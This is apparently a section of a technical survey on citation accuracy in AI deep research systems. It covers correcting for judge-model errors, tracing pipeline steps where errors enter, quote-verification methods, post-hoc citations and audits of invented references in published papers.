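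### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A judge model can check all 300 pairs, which removes the sampling error but adds errors of its own. Two numbers describe these. Sensitivity is the share of faulty pairs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound pairs that it passes. If the judge flags 25% of a report's pairs, the estimated share that are truly wrong is

(flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

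If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 flags 25% of pairs, the estimated true error rate is (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.15/0.70, or about 21%. At that rate, 214 of 1,000 pairs would be wrong. The judge would flag 171 of these and 79 of the 786 sound pairs, for a total of 250. Almost a third of its flags would be false alarms, and it would miss 43 real errors.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity it uses. Suppose the auditors estimate specificity by giving the judge 50 pairs they know to be sound, and it passes 45. The confidence interval for that 90% runs from 79% to 96%, and across that range the formula gives an error rate from about 6% to 27%. Because most pairs are sound, a small error in specificity changes the result more than the same error in sensitivity. The test pairs should also come from reports like the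 one under audit.

Newer judges make fewer mistakes but still need this correction. *SciTrue* (2026), which tests models on scientific claims with tables and figures as evidence, reports an F1 score of 86.3 out of 100 for Claude Fable 5. Swapped legends and categories in figures were among the changes that led the models to make errors.

Judge errors also distort comparisons between systems. If a judge with the sensitivity and specificity above flags 20% of one system's citations and 30% of another's, the corrected error rates are 14% and 29%. The second system's corrected rate is about twice the first's, while its raw rate is only 50% higher. If the judge is stricter with one system's writing style, no single correction will work for both.

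### Whether citations raise trust when they shouldn't

Two experiments suggest that readers give credit for citations without checking them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. The links were relevant search results for some participants and links from other people's questions for the rest.

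Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, even random ones, though relevant citations raised trust more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and checking meant only hovering over a link to see its address. Those who checked gave lower ratings. The researchers expected this because they thought people check when they are already suspicious, but seeing an irrelevant address could also have lowered their trust.

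*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. Participants saw answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. The experiment randomly varied whether the answers had reference links and whether those links were valid. Links increased trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and invalid links did so as much as valid ones. The effect was larger for people with less education.

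The studies disagree about whether readers trust bad links less than good ones, perhaps because they used different kinds of bad link. A link taken from an unrelated question about football is obviously out of place under an answer about the moon, but an invented or broken link can look suitable. Citations that pass a check of topic but fail a check of support are more like the invented or broken links. If anything, they should be harder to notice, since the link works and the page is relevant.

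Neither experiment used long research reports or expert readers, who may be more careful. But a reader of a long report has far more to check. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, points out that people get a convenient answer before they face the work of verifying it, and that they may lack the time, database access or background knowledge to do so.

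## Finding the step where an error entered

A failed claim-source pair shows that a report contains an error, but not where the error entered. In a deep research system, several models may have processed the claim before it appeared in the report, and the right repair depends on which of them introduced the error.

### One claim, seven steps

Suppose a survey of 412 nurses at two hospitals found that 19% of those who napped on night shifts reported a medication error in the past month, compared with 27% of those who did not. The nurses who napped also worked on quieter wards. The table shows how a system distorts this finding at every step.

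| Step | What happens to the claim | What happens to the citation |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The search engine returns a press release that omits the quieter wards. | It points to the press release instead of the survey. |
| Extraction | "19% of nurses who napped reported an error, compared with 27% of those who did not." The month and the two hospitals are gone. | It keeps the web address but loses the place on the page. |
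| Summary | "Nurses who nap make fewer errors (19% against 27%)." Reported errors have become actual errors. | The summary lists three pages together, so nothing shows which one gave the figures. |
| Notes | "Napping cuts nurses' errors by 30%." An association has become a cause. | The note keeps one of the three pages, perhaps the wrong one. |
| Outline | "Naps improve safety." The figures and the nurses are gone. | The outline has no citations. |
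| Draft | "Napping cuts errors by 30% among night-shift workers." The finding now covers other occupations. | The model renumbers the sources, and the reference leads to a different page. |
| Edit | "Naps prevent almost a third of errors at night." Even the workers are gone. | The edit deletes a neighbouring sentence that held the reference. |

By contrast, the main model in the open system MS-Agent writes its plan before any search, so the plan can reflect only the user's request and the model's memory.

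### How losses compound

If each of five steps keeps 95% of claims intact, and failures at different steps are independent, 77% of claims (0.95⁵) are intact after the last step. If each step also keeps 95% of citations intact, again independently, only 60% of claims are intact and have an intact citation.

Failures at different steps are probably not independent, because a claim with three qualifications is at risk at every step and models of the same family may make the same mistakes. If each of five steps damaged 5% of the claims, 95% would survive if the steps all damaged the same claims, and 75% if they all damaged different ones. Independent failures would leave about 77%, which is close to the worst case. A later step can also repair an earlier error if the model has access to the source.

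The steps are unlikely to be equally reliable. If four steps each keep 99% of claims intact and a fifth keeps 70%, 67% of claims are intact at the end. Making the four good steps perfect would raise that only to 70%, while improving the weak step to 95% would raise it to 91%.

### What repeated rewriting does to a text

Several experiments measure how errors compound by making models process their own output repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts out of English and back up to 100 times. In one original news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell from the lorry and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version produced after 100 rounds through Thai, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

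Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved facts much better than translation through Thai. When the chain mixed several languages and models, the share of statements that matched the original fell below 8% within ten rounds, leaving little room for further decline. In rephrasing without translation, the decline was steadier and had not levelled off after 100 rounds. Stricter instructions and a temperature near zero both slowed the loss in translation. At that temperature, factual accuracy declined slightly for two rounds and then held steady.

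In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article through 100 calls to Gemini 3 Flash, telling the model each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived. Names tended to last, while hedges, quotations and details of the evidence disappeared. Asking the model at the end to write for a human reader recovered almost nothing, because the final call had only the shortened text. The instruction encouraged omissions, so a request to preserve everything might have kept more.

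Most of that loss came in the first 20 steps, by which point only about nine details remained. If details had been lost at a constant rate that left nine after 100 steps, about 21 would have remained after 20. This matters for deep research systems because they have few steps, so they operate where losses are fastest.

Paraphrasing can change how certain a claim sounds even when the facts stay the same. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of sentences from radiology reports more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. If each paraphrase had independently made 20% of the sentences more certain, and none had restored a hedge, the figure after five would have been 67%. For scientific findings, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase. These rates come from a judge model, and people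 agreed only weakly with one another about which of two sentences was more certain.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty reduced the share of altered scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but that doesn't help a reader of any one sentence. Setting the temperature to zero made the paraphrases less faithful, mostly by increasing their certainty. But Mohamed's team found that a low temperature preserved facts, and Peters and Chin-Yee found that it reduced overgeneralisation. Developers should therefore test the setting against the error they most want to avoid.

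Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested editing instead of paraphrasing. A model changed a document, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into separate files, and was then told to reverse the change, so any difference from the original was an error. After 20 such interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. Newer models may do better, since the November 2024 version of GPT-4o preserved 15% and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, preserved 72%.

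Most documents decayed in large, sudden drops, even though the averages fell gradually. Rounds that lost at least ten percentage points accounted for 81% to 97% of the total loss, depending on the model, and many other rounds were nearly perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while stronger ones mostly altered what they kept, and alterations are harder to notice.

Laban and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) but only 60% of documents ten times as long. Removing irrelevant files from the input improved the results of four models by 3 to 8 points by the end. Giving the same four models tools to edit files and run code lowered their results by an average of 6 points, although the software around the models was basic.

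### Testing each model against its own inputs

These experiments repeat one task, but each step of a research system does a different one. Hirsch and colleagues look for the weak step by comparing each model's output only with what that model received. This test doesn't check whether the input is correct, so a model that repeats another model's mistake passes.

For each sentence that needs a citation, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) works through four questions and stops at the first failure.

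1. Do the inputs support the sentence? The judge copies out the supporting passages, and software confirms that they appear word for word. If they do not fully support the sentence, the error is a *hallucination*.
2. Is there still enough support without the passages that have no citation? If not, the error is *uncited input reliance*.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is *uncited output*.
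4. Do its citations cover the passages it needs? If not, the error is *insufficient citations*.

A model wrote in a note that the accounting firm PwC's investment in AI was $1 billion, about 0.5% of annual fee income, and cited a press release for both figures. The press release contained only the first. The second came from other documents in the model's input, which the note did not cite.

A simpler test for verbatim snippets is to check whether the full page supports them, because taking a passage out of context can change its meaning.

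Hirsch and colleagues applied these tests to three open systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. The table shows the share of sampled sentences or snippets with an error. The orchestrator is the coordinating model that assembles the final report.

| Output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summary of one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
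| Summary of several pages | 62.0% | – | – |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Plan | 22.0% | – | – |
| Reporter's draft | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator's text | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Unlike its snippets, AI-Q's summaries both reword the text and combine pages. MS-Agent's single-page summaries had almost no errors, so combining pages probably introduces more errors than rewording does. The comparison is imperfect because the two systems use different models and AI-Q's summaries come from an outside search service.

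Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in AI-Q's research notes but only 31% of those made by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% of the researcher's errors and none of the orchestrator's. This is probably because both systems give the orchestrator a stronger model. TrajectoryKit uses the small model gpt-oss-20b throughout, and most of its errors at every stage were hallucinations. But nobody has tested this explanation by running one system with the same model in every role.

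### Where the errors in final reports came from

Many faulty notes never reach the final report, so the researchers traced errors backward from the report itself. They started with sentences that failed a check of citation recall, the share of statements that their citations fully support, and tested each one against the orchestrator's inputs. If the inputs supported the sentence, the researchers followed the supporting passages back to the model that had produced them and repeated the test.

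In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors (200 of about 236) arose at the orchestrator, 14.8% at the researcher and 0.4% at the searcher. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% and the reporter, which writes the first draft, caused the rest. In TrajectoryKit, the orchestrator caused all the errors.

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator involved citations, and the most common was leaving them out. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, the figure was 99%, partly because it sometimes cited internal note codes that mean nothing to a reader. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source.

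The 84.7% figure may understate the damage done at earlier steps. The search works backward and stops at the first failed test, so if two models damaged a sentence, the error is attributed only to the later one. The orchestrator's share shows how many errors a developer would find there first, and fixing them might reveal others from earlier steps.

AI-Q also shows why multiplying error rates can mislead. If every claim passed from a snippet to a note to the report, and errors were independent, only 19% of sentences would be sound, but citation recall was 58.7%. One reason may be that the researcher's notes arrive with the original snippets attached, so the orchestrator can bypass a faulty note. The orchestrator also chooses what to use, and its choices may not be random.

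To validate the method, two people classified each of 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched the final label for 76% of the sentences (kappa 0.62), while the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71. Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is about 63% to 86%. The judge and the people selected the same supporting passages 75% of the time. Selecting a wrong passage can lead the search to the wrong model, so longer traces are less certain. The validation did not cover the other two systems.

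### Two repairs and the problem of editing

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two repairs to AI-Q on 50 tasks. One replaced the researcher's notes with the snippets they were based on, a simple form of drafting from raw quotes. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions forbidding it to use uncited information.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality score |
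|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both gains in recall are about 5 percentage points, but each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains could be due to chance. Comparing the versions task by task might give a clearer answer. The evidence that using snippets improves precision is somewhat stronger.

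The added instruction mostly changed the kind of citation error. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70% to 60%. The combined share of the other two kinds, uncited input reliance and insufficient citations, must therefore have roughly doubled, from 22% to 47%. A model can satisfy an instruction to cite by attaching a reference that supports only part of the sentence.

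Editing a finished report can undo such gains. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues asked five deep research systems to revise their own reports. The systems made more than 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16% to 28% of the content that had met the test's criteria. For the four systems that cite sources, the share of cited claims that were supported fell in 35 of 36 comparisons. When asked only to reflect on its report and revise it, Perplexity's system returned a report with no citations 68% of the time.

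For OpenAI's system, giving the revision to a separate model reduced the damage to earlier content from 30% to 11% when the user had asked for a change of content. But support for cited claims fell by 30 points, compared with 22 points when the original system made the revision. Chen and colleagues used models from 2025, so these losses may have changed.

### A diagnostic procedure

A developer can trace an error only if the system has saved what each model received. The log should contain:

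- every search query, its results and the full text of each page as the system retrieved it;
- the complete input and output of every model call, with the model's name and settings;
- the web address behind each citation number at every step;
- every version of the notes, outline and draft, including each edit.

Opening the web page later is unreliable because the page may have changed or may block the checker. In TrajectoryKit, the researchers couldn't test the search engine's excerpts because they didn't have the underlying documents.

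With the log in hand, the developer can work backwards from a faulty sentence.

1. Compare the sentence with the saved text of its cited sources. If a cited address is not in the log of retrieved pages, a model has invented or altered it.
2. Compare successive drafts to see whether an edit changed the sentence or removed its citation.
3. Put the four questions to the sentence, using the inputs of the model that wrote it.
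4. If it passes, find the passages that support it and test them against *their* inputs. Continue until a test fails or the trail reaches a saved page.
5. After finding a failure, check the earlier steps as well, in case there is another one.
6. If every step passes but the sentence still misreports its source, have a person read the whole chain.

One AI-Q report stated that the US Space Force planned to put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases. The orchestrator passed the test because the claim was in the researcher's notes, and the researcher passed because it was in a search summary. The summary failed because none of the web pages it summarized mentioned such a plan. By then the claim had citations to three real web pages, and checking the orchestrator alone would not have revealed the problem.

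Steps 5 and 6 allow for several errors in one chain. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) points out that research on finding faults usually assumes a single decisive error, though small errors may accumulate. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a method that, like the one above, separates errors that begin at a step from errors carried over from earlier steps. That method also discards errors that the system later corrects.

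Tracking claims instead of rereading every action helps with long logs. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records where each claim first appears, where the system starts to rely on it and which later steps reuse it. The program then looks for evidence and marks the steps that depend on unsupported or contradicted claims. A failed search or a guess that the system later drops doesn't count as an error.

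Developers should also trace some answers that look right. Wang and colleagues studied 2,790 logs of systems answering research questions and found at least one harmful error in 36.9% of the successful runs.

Software can suggest where to look, but a person should confirm the diagnosis before anyone redesigns a system based on it. In *BLADE* (2026), a test of fault-finding in general multi-model systems, the best method identified the right step 57.6% of the time and the right model 66.8%.

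The repair depends on the type of error.

| Error | Repair |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Give the model source passages instead of summaries, or use a stronger model at that step. Reject sentences with no supporting passage. |
| Uncited input reliance | Make the earlier step attach its sources, or remove uncited material before the model writes. |
| Uncited output | Have software flag factual sentences without a citation and return them to the model. |
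| Insufficient citations | Store source identifiers with each claim, and have software combine them whenever a model merges claims. |
| Snippet missing context | Extract the surrounding sentences and any heading or table label. |
| Damage during editing | Restrict the edit to the relevant passage, then compare all claims and citations before and after. |

The AI-Q test covered only the use of source passages and the instruction against uncited material, so the other repairs are reasonable inferences from the errors. A developer should make one change at a time, rerun the same tasks, and count each error type separately. In a combined count, a fall in missing citations could hide a rise in incomplete ones.

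## Writing from retrieved passages and verbatim quotes

Each time a model rewrites a source, it can drop a qualification or lose a citation. Some systems reduce this risk by storing a word-for-word supporting quote with each claim, which software can look up in the source. The model may still misread the quote, but a reader who doubts the claim only has to compare it with a sentence or two.

### The first systems that quoted

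Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained GPT-3 to search, follow links, scroll and quote in a simple text browser. If the words it quoted appeared on the page, the software saved them with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved extracts. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to ones people had written with the same browser. Some of the model's false statements came from unreliable pages, and the others were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining information.

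Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, 2022) built GopherCite, which answers a question with a claim, a page title and a quote from that page. After a short period of training, the model copied quotes perfectly only about 75% of the time. The researchers therefore made it write only words that continued a passage in the source when it was inside a quote.

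Exact quotes are not necessarily useful. The model underlying GopherCite, when required to quote exactly but given no special training, gave a plausible and supported answer to only 21% of questions that asked for an explanation. Training on people's ratings and picking the best of 16 answers to each question raised this to 67%. On factual questions, GopherCite reached 80%, close to the 84% for answers and evidence that people had selected.

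### Choosing the passages before writing

GopherCite writes its claim first and its quote second. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order.

1. A model copies out the passages it wants to use. Software searches the documents for each one and drops any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it will write, and puts the groups in order.
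3. The model writes each sentence from its group, which then serves as the sentence's citation.

They compared this with the method from ALCE, in which a model writes its text and cites whole documents in one step. Both methods used Gemini. The table shows human raters' results for a version of their method that combined the last two steps.

| Task | What the text cites | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check |
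|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Whole documents | 87.6% | 59 |
| Answering questions | Selected passages | 94.4% | 35 |
| Summarizing several documents | Whole documents | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summarizing several documents | Selected passages | 79.9% | 22 |

The paper reports a saving in checking time of more than 50%, which is correct for summaries, but the saving for answers was 41%. Support for summaries fell, probably because a short extract is less likely than a whole document to contain every detail of a sentence. About 42% of the 109 unsupported sentences had partial support, and the missing details were often in the rest of the sentence containing the passage or in the next sentence. A system should therefore also store the sentences around a quote.

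Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, measured how the amount of source text given to a model affects whether the sources support its cited claims. A small model wrote 63 research briefs from papers found by a search. The sources supported 45% of its cited claims when it was given the first 400 characters of each paper (about 60 words), and 58% when it was given the first 1,500. Most of the gain came between 400 and 800 characters. Because the text always began at the start of the paper, the gain may have come partly from including text beyond the title and abstract, not just from the added length.

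### Pointing to sentences instead of copying them

In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) numbered every sentence in the source and trained two small models to cite the numbers. If a model cites sentences 12 to 14, software can print those sentences directly from the source, so the model can't miscopy them.

The two models scored 72.0 and 69.2 on citation F1, which combines recall and precision. GPT-4o, given only instructions and one example, scored 65.6, and its citations were longer, at about six sentences each. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the test was not fully independent.

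GPT-4o's correctness score fell from 78.2 to 69.4 when it had to cite. The better of the trained models scored 71.7 with citations, compared with 67.6 for ordinary answering. Training therefore removed the drop, although GPT-4o without citations still scored highest. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at answering and citing at once.

Developers can now get the exact position of a cited passage without training a model. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits each document into sentences and returns every cited passage with its location. For example, if the document reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and Claude writes that the grass is green, the software returns the first sentence and its character positions, 0 to 20. For a PDF, it gives the location only by page number, so a developer who wants the exact place still has to search the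 page.

Anthropic states that these citations cannot point to anything outside the supplied documents, and that in its own tests they had better recall and precision than citations produced by prompting. This rules out invented references, but the model can still cite the wrong passage or none at all. Anthropic warns that the model may produce few or no citations when asked only for structured data, and advises developers who extract values to check that each one has a citation. The feature can't cite images, or scanned pages without extractable text, which excludes many older papers and any number that appears only in a chart.

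### OpenScholar

OpenScholar applies retrieval to scientific literature. The research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington built it on 45 million open-access papers, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Its index holds snippets from the papers' full text, so the model can find details that abstracts leave out.

Software retrieves snippets, ranks them and passes the best to a language model, which drafts an answer with citations. The model writes a critique of the draft, the system retrieves more papers to fill gaps in the citations, and the model revises. Ai2 used examples produced by this loop to train a small model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The rest of the system also works with other models, such as GPT-4o.

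The announcement credits this design with more useful and trustworthy answers but gives no accuracy figures. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) independently tested OpenScholar alongside other systems. Each system wrote related-work sections for 63 recent papers after seeing only their abstracts. No system had a geometric mean above 31% across the benchmark's seven measures.

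That result is weak evidence about OpenScholar's citations. It was a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low, and one of the scores was based on how often other authors had cited the sources. Patel and colleagues also ran OpenScholar with Llama-4-Scout instead of the model that Ai2 had trained for it. DR Tulu, one of OpenScholar's successors, materially overstated more than half of its conclusions in Singha Roy and colleagues' study of smoothing.

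### Checking a quote

Invented quotations have reached courts and governments. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that quoted court opinions ChatGPT had made up. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report that contained, among other errors, a made-up quotation attributed to a real court case. In both cases, looking up each quotation in its source would have shown that it was invented.

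Software can do this for any system that stores its quotes:

1. Save the quote with the document's identifier and version, the page, and the positions of the quote's first and last characters.
2. Make a comparison copy of the quote and of the document. In both copies, delete any hyphen between two letters, along with any line break after it. Then turn each run of spaces and line breaks into a single space, and make all quotation marks straight.
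3. Search the document's copy for the quote's copy, starting at the saved position. Accept only an exact match.
4. If there is a match, replace the saved quote with the document's original characters.
5. If there is no match, look for the most similar passage. If one is close, replace the quote with the document's wording and mark it as repaired. If not, reject the quote.
6. Give a judge model or a person the claim, the quote and the paragraph around it, and ask whether the source supports the claim. Do this after a repair as well, because the model may have based the claim on the wrong words.

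Step 2 removes hyphens from both copies because the text of a PDF doesn't show whether a hyphen at the end of a line belongs to the word. Hyphens between digits have to stay, or "10-15 patients" would match "1015 patients". Some standard text cleanup methods cause a similar error by turning 10² into 102. If the quote contains an ellipsis, the software should search for each part in order and show the judge the omitted words.

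Here is an invented passage as it might come out of a PDF:

```
Of the 64 hives, 41 survived the winter. Survival was higher in well-
insulated hives, but these had also been the larger colonies in autumn.
```

Suppose a model writes that well-insulated hives were more likely to survive, and quotes "Survival was higher in well-insulated hives". A plain search for the quote fails because the source has a line break after "well-". The comparison copies of the quote and the source both have "wellinsulated", so the quote matches. The claim also passes the last step because it only describes an association. If the model had written that insulation *helps* hives survive, the quote would still match, but the judge should reject the claim after reading the rest of the source sentence.

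The model's draft also includes the claim that most of the hives died, supported by the quote "Of the 64 hives, 14 survived the winter". The quote has no exact match, but the closest passage differs only in having 41 instead of 14, so about 95% of the characters agree. A 90% similarity cutoff, which works well for checking titles, would accept the quote. The exact search rejects it, and the software changes 14 to 41. The corrected quote means that 64% of the hives survived, which contradicts the claim, so the claim has to be removed.

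### What an exact match does not prove

**The quote may be missing its context.** The first hive quote leaves out that the insulated colonies were larger. Hirsch and colleagues found missing context in a small share of verbatim snippets.

A quoted source may be reporting someone else's view. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page that described the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. Menick and colleagues found that raters considered 59% of GopherCite's answers to the test plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative, compared with 21% for the underlying model without quotes. A quote from a research paper can mislead in the same way when its authors dispute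 the quoted finding, so it helps to record who makes each statement.

**Other passages may contradict the quoted one.** Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method encourages a model to choose references that convince raters, even if those references don't fairly represent the evidence. GopherCite's training had a similar weakness, because the model that scored its answers was given the quote but not the rest of the page. A better check is to search again for evidence against the claim, as Singha Roy and colleagues did.

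The source may be unreliable. One WebGPT answer, based on an untrustworthy page, included the claim that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". A list of approved sources would only partly help because, as Menick and colleagues point out, even good sources such as Wikipedia contain errors, and no list would cover every claim.

### Citations attached after the fact

A quote can match its source and support the claim even if the model didn't use it to produce the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. For example, a model may know from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite whatever page mentions Berlin. The citation is correct if that page names the capital, even though the page had no effect on the answer, but wrong if the page only covers Berlin's nightlife.

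They tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. It writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, where it provided no evidence, and asked the same question again.

The table covers the cases in which the model repeated the phrase.

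| Where the researchers planted the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that it had not cited before | 57% |
| A passage that it had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract describes up to 57% of citations as unfaithful. That figure is how often one model cited a passage containing a planted phrase in the worst of three conditions, not the share of its ordinary citations that were added after the fact. The model might also have cited some of the relevant passages on a second try without the planted words, and the researchers describe no control run that would show how often. That possibility is less likely to explain the 12% rate for random passages.

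Choosing passages before writing the answer offers some protection against citation errors. WebGPT and Attribute First work in this order, while GopherCite writes its claim first and then the quote. The examples used to train LongCite were also made answer first: a model wrote the answer, then software looked for matching passages. But even passages chosen first may not have shaped the answer, because a model can select ones that agree with what it learned in training.

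A more direct test is to change a fact in the passage and run the system again. If the hive passage now gives 51 survivors and the model still writes 41, the number didn't come from the passage.

### Declining when no passage supports a claim

GopherCite can reply "I don't know" when its best answer gets a low score from the model that predicts people's ratings. When it answered only the 70% of questions whose best answers scored highest, the share of plausible and supported answers rose from 80% to about 90% for factual questions, and from 67% to about 80% for explanations.

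These percentages leave out the good answers that the system withheld. If the system answers all of 100 factual questions, it gives about 80 good answers and 20 bad ones, while if it answers only 70, it gives about 63 good and 7 bad. Declining the other 30 therefore prevents 13 bad answers but withholds 17 good ones. For explanations, declining prevents about 19 bad answers and withholds 11 good ones. Each set had only about 120 questions, so all these numbers are rough.

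A report-writing system can leave out individual claims that it can't support. Chaganti tested this by having software remove unsupported claims from draft briefs. The share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 44% to 69%, but the briefs became less complete. They had cited 39% of the papers that the human authors cited on the same topic, and after the removals they cited only 27%. Rewriting weak claims or finding new citations for them gave similar results.

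The repairs may have helped slightly. Chaganti's overall score, the product of the two measures, rose from 0.17 for the original draft to between 0.18 and 0.20 after the repairs, although Chaganti concludes that no repair beat the original. Nearly a third of the cited claims still lacked support after the removals, so the removal software also made mistakes. The test used one small model with short excerpts, and a better model might have needed fewer repairs.

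Some true claims cannot be supported with a quote. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was ever an AI researcher. No source is likely to state this, and proving it would require knowing every president's occupations. Claims about a whole literature, such as "no trial has tested this drug in children", have the same problem. Instead of a quote, the summary can state which databases the system searched, with what terms, and when.

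When an ordinary claim has no supporting quote, the system can search once more and then narrow the claim to what the best passage supports. If nothing supports the narrower claim, the system should leave the claim out or state that it found no evidence.

### What these methods cost

| Method | Computation | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GopherCite | Up to 64 candidate answers per question | One quote per answer, although some claims need several |
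| Attribute First | Separate model calls for selecting, planning and writing | Details that lie just outside the chosen passages |
| LongCite | One call | Requires a specially trained model |
| Anthropic's Citations | One call, with slightly more input | Only text that the software can extract |
| OpenScholar | Repeated rounds of retrieval and revision | Only open-access papers |

Having the model point to a passage's position in the source is cheaper than having it copy the passage, because the model writes only a short reference and software inserts the quoted text. Anthropic doesn't charge for that text as output. Checking whether each quote supports its claim costs extra with every method.

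Readability suffers little as long as the model writes its own sentences based on the quotes instead of inserting them into the text. Raters gave Attribute First 4.9 out of 5 for fluency on both tasks, at least as high as the ALCE method's scores. Its answers scored slightly lower for helpfulness, at 4.5 compared with 4.7.

Missing full text is a harder problem to solve. Even though Chaganti studied machine learning and language technology, where most papers are free to read, only 656 of the 1,062 documents had full text. For the rest, the model had at most a title, an abstract and a snippet. A system that accepts only quoted evidence will tend to favour papers it can open, so a summary may omit an important study because it is behind a paywall. Listing the relevant papers the system found but could not read would at least show readers what the summary may have missed.

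## Keeping invented references out of the published record

Authors who paste a model's references into a manuscript without checking them can end up publishing citations to works that don't exist. In May 2026, two groups of researchers published large audits of how often this happens. One group estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references, while the other found 4,046 in papers from more than three years.

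### Why the two largest audits disagree

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers authors post before peer review). They searched two databases for each title, found no match for about 1.5% of the references, and then looked for those on Google Scholar.

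Because some unmatched references are real, Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall share of invented references instead of classifying each one. The unmatched share had been fairly steady until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They treated that level as background and counted only the later rise above it as invented. By August 2025, the rise was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities.

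The figure of 146,932 is an estimate, and "about 150,000" would convey its precision better. The data end in August, so the last four months of 2025 are a projection. Almost two-thirds of the monthly total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a 10% sample and apparently multiplied the result by ten. The method also assumes that the background would have stayed level without language models. If authors had begun citing more works that databases miss, the method would count those as invented too.

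Topaz, Roguin and colleagues published the smaller figure in a letter to *The Lancet*. Their software checked open-access papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that the team included only references with a PubMed identifier (the number PubMed gives each article), which excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references. They counted a reference as fabricated if none of four databases contained its title, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

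A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so the *Lancet* audit could catch an invented reference only if the reference carried another article's number.

The gap remains even if the comparison covers only PubMed Central in the second half of 2025. Papers there have about 51 references each, so at Zhao and colleagues' rate, 10,000 papers would contain nearly 1,400 invented references, but the *Lancet* audit found 51. If the rest were all among the references without PubMed numbers, just over 1% of those references would be invented. That is plausible, so their exclusion could explain the whole gap, though the *Lancet* team did not check them.

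The smaller number is best read as a minimum. Interviewed by 林 (2026) for *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91% after human reviewers had checked its results. But as Practical Neurology points out, the validation measured how many of the flagged references were fabricated, not how many fabricated references the software missed.

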